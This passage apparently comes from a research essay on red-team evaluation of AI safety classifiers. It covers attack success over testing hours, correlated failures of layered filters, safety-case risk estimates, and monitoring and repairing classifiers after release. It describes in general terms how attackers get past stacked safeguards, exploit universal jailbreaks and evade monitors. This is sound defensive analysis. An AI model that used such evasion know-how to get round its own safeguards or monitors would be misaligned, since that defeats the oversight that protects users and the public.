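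The measured attack success rate depends on when testing stops. Suppose testers get a model protected by classifier A to answer two of ten harmful requests within an hour, and no more in the next 99 hours. Classifier B blocks all ten requests for 50 hours, until a tester finds a jailbreak that works on every one. B looks better than A after ten hours and much worse after 100.

Clymer and colleagues would plot how many requests each tester has got answered after each hour of work. Plotting the same count against queries made and money spent is also useful, because attackers have different limits. Someone whose accounts keep getting closed is limited mainly by queries, while someone who runs automated attacks is limited mainly by money.

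Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps in an automated attack to see whether it succeeds more often. The same check works for human testing. If a second hundred hours still produces new successful attacks, testing ended too early to show where the number of successful attacks levels off.

They also recommend checking, for each request, whether any of the attacks works. If one attack works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, reporting two separate success rates of 50% doesn't show that an attacker with both can get every request answered.

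### Filters that miss the same attacks

Many companies run several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters miss a harmful input with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The second term is the covariance. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will jointly miss 1% if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance adds 4.5 percentage points and they jointly miss 5.5%. Adding the second filter then removes a little under half of the misses, compared with nine tenths if the errors were independent.

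Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how alike real safeguards are. The seven safeguards they tested included a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two activation probes, a filter for improbable text and a prompt that encouraged the model to refuse. They ran an attack program against each safeguard separately, using the same 100 harmful requests, and recorded which requests got an answer. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations in these results ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

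The experiment couldn't show whether the safeguards themselves fail alike, because some requests are easier to get answered than others even without safeguards. Repeated runs of the attack against the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62, and accounting for these differences in difficulty removed 71% of the association between the safeguards.

The measured correlations also can't go into the formula for two filters, because the formula requires both filters to read the same input and the attack generated a different prompt for each safeguard. A developer has to test the complete stack, since an attacker who faces it will look for inputs that pass every layer, which neither set of measurements captures. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combined safeguards directly. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, these attacks succeeded more often than the separate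 measurements predicted.

Testing with layers removed is also useful, because some may contribute nothing. The guard model cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard, which compares the model's answers to slightly altered copies of a request, lowered the rate only to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. One of the probes separated ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but blocked none of the optimised prompts. The guard model was also weaker than the 3% figure suggests, because a different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. These figures come from a small, weakly protected model from 2023, so they are poor estimates for current commercial systems.

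Filters may fail together less often if they use different evidence. Timm and colleagues recommend checking the request, the model's reasoning, its internal activations and the answer. An operator should also avoid revealing which layer blocked a request. If two independent filters each miss 1% of random attempts, getting past both takes about 10,000 attempts on average, but only about 200 if the attacker can find a trick for each filter separately and then combine the two. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work in which attackers broke a series of safeguards one after another.

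### From hours of testing to an estimate of risk

Companies can use a safety case to decide whether a classifier is safe enough to release, since even a good effort curve isn't enough to settle that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use. In the simplest safety case, a company argues that its model can't provide dangerous help at all. If the model can, the company has to base its argument on the model's safeguards.

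Clymer and colleagues propose the following calculation:

1. The testers' curves give E(r), the time needed to get r harmful requests past the safeguards. A separate test estimates how much time account bans add.
2. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (a), the damage from one success (D), and how long people keep trying. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time, both without any AI model and with an unguarded one.
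3. The developer adjusts the second of these curves for the safeguards. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded model and r/Q + E(r) days with a guarded one. The chance of success after those requests stays the same.
4. The developer averages this chance over the times people are willing to spend, and multiplies it by a and D. Subtracting the expected damage in a world without the model gives the added risk.

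In symbols, the expected yearly damage is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. (The paper's formula for the risk without an AI model uses the curve for the unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

For example, suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and an unguarded model gives anyone who works for ten weeks a 5% chance of success, with no gain from working longer. If a fifth of them would keep going for ten weeks, an average of 0.2 attempts a year will succeed. Now suppose that evading the safeguards adds ten weeks, and only 5% of the people would continue for twenty weeks. The average falls to 0.05. If 0.02 attempts a year would succeed without any AI model, the safeguards cut the risk added by the model from 0.18 to 0.03 successes a year.

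One of the weakest premises is the estimate of how persistent attackers are. Nobody has good data on this, and Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement. If 10% of the people in the example kept trying for twenty weeks, the added risk would be 0.08, almost three times as high. The testers' results must also be extrapolated, because few tests give one person close to ten weeks to evade a classifier.

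Sharing is another serious problem, because if someone posts a universal jailbreak, the risk in the example returns to nearly 0.2 successes a year. When Clymer and colleagues simulated such a leak with their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, since each attempt takes a long time. A developer who repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month would act soon enough. A one-month response would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days, such as some cyberattacks, and they leave that case unsolved.

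The calculation also assumes that attackers send a guarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one. A sensible attacker would ask the guarded model only about the steps they can't learn from other sources, so the evasion might take much less time than E(r). Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one so that any error overstates the risk. They also warn that too many cautious choices could cause needless alarms.

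The resulting number is an unreliable forecast of actual harm, but it is more useful for finding out which changes matter. In the example, a developer can compare the effect of making evasion take another week with the effect of removing leaked jailbreaks sooner. Critics can also challenge each estimate separately, which is hard to do when a company only says that its safeguards are strong.

### What happens after release

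A released classifier faces many more attackers than it did in any test, so testing has to continue after release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests repeating evaluations or running a jailbreak bounty to get continuous information about risk. Clymer and colleagues also propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. The price is useful evidence because if anyone can buy a working jailbreak for $500, evading the classifier costs no more than that, however long the original testers took.

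People who find a jailbreak need a safe way to report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) describes inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that keep findings from the public. Trying to get harmful answers from a model may also break a company's rules, and legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply. A company can address many of these problems before release by publishing a reporting address, giving written permission for testing, and agreeing when researchers may publish.

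Monitoring can detect some changes that nobody reports. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared a classifier's most recent scores with an earlier sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The method detected 86.8% of the changes he created. When it compared 100 scores at a time, detection took about 40 inputs on average. However, most of these changes replaced harmless requests with harmful ones, so the test didn't measure whether the monitor could detect a drop in the classifier's accuracy. On mixed traffic like a real service's, false alarms rose more than fivefold unless he recalibrated the monitor.

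A skilled attacker may send too few requests to change the overall distribution. A second classifier can help by flagging inputs where it disagrees with the main one. In Leong's tests, one such classifier flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the main classifier. But an attacker who took both into account could get low scores from both on 11 of 20 prompts.

Monitors also need checks for technical failures. Leong limited three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to 16 tokens per response. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because they ran out of tokens first. If the software treats an empty response as a normal score, the monitor can stop working without anyone noticing.

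The developer has to repair the classifier before many people can use a newly found jailbreak. In 2024 Alwin Peng and colleagues proposed generating many variants of a new jailbreak and training the classifier on them, so that the repair covers more than the original wording. Sangfor later used a similar process for its 16-hour repairs. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its classifier every 24 hours.

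Developers should test this repair process separately, because the main test may produce too few successful jailbreaks to exercise it. Clymer and colleagues suggest creating several variants of each successful jailbreak and giving each variant to a different tester. The developer can then measure how long each tester's variant keeps working as repairs are made. The same test should include old attacks and harmless requests, since a repair can reopen an earlier weakness or raise the false positive rate.

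A new model needs a new full test, even when the classifier stays the same. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the same type of activation probe blocked none of the optimised prompts on one model and 49% on another. A new product with different safeguards also needs its own test. GovAI recommends that requirements become stricter as a model's biological capabilities increase, and that companies report how they reassess safeguards after new findings. The AI Security Institute includes new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can affect a model's capabilities. A company should decide which changes will trigger a new test before release, when it isn't yet under pressure to keep a popular product online.

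### Is adaptive testing too expensive?

Skilled testers are scarce, and hundreds of hours of their work can delay a release. Small companies may be unable to do this for every update. But much of the work in past evaluations came from poor access. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 study of nine image defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the inventors hadn't released the code. A company can avoid this extra work by giving testers a working copy of its classifier.

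Developers can also save expert time by running automated attacks first and by limiting the full procedure to models that could help cause very serious harm. A filter for rude comments doesn't need months of testing by specialists. If developers skip adaptive tests on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, real attackers may be the first to try adaptive attacks on it.

### Will a published standard become the next target?

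Developers will train their classifiers to pass any test that buyers or governments take seriously, which makes a pass less informative, an example of Goodhart's law. A failure is still good evidence of weakness, so a published test can remain useful as a minimum standard even after it stops distinguishing good classifiers from excellent ones.

The FAR.AI test is somewhat hard to memorise, because its building blocks can form more than 100 million attacks and a tester can draw a new sample each time. But every attack uses one of only 23 core strategies, so a classifier trained on all 23 could pass without being much better at stopping other kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues plan to revise the standard as new methods appear.

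A standard can make the test procedure public while keeping the attacks secret. Companies can publish their threat model, false positive rate, grading rules and testing hours, while an outside organisation chooses new attacks for each test. Only new attacks can test the classifier against something its developer hasn't prepared for, but they make it harder to compare this year's results with last year's. The tester should therefore also run some of the old attacks, both to allow that comparison and to check that earlier fixes still work.
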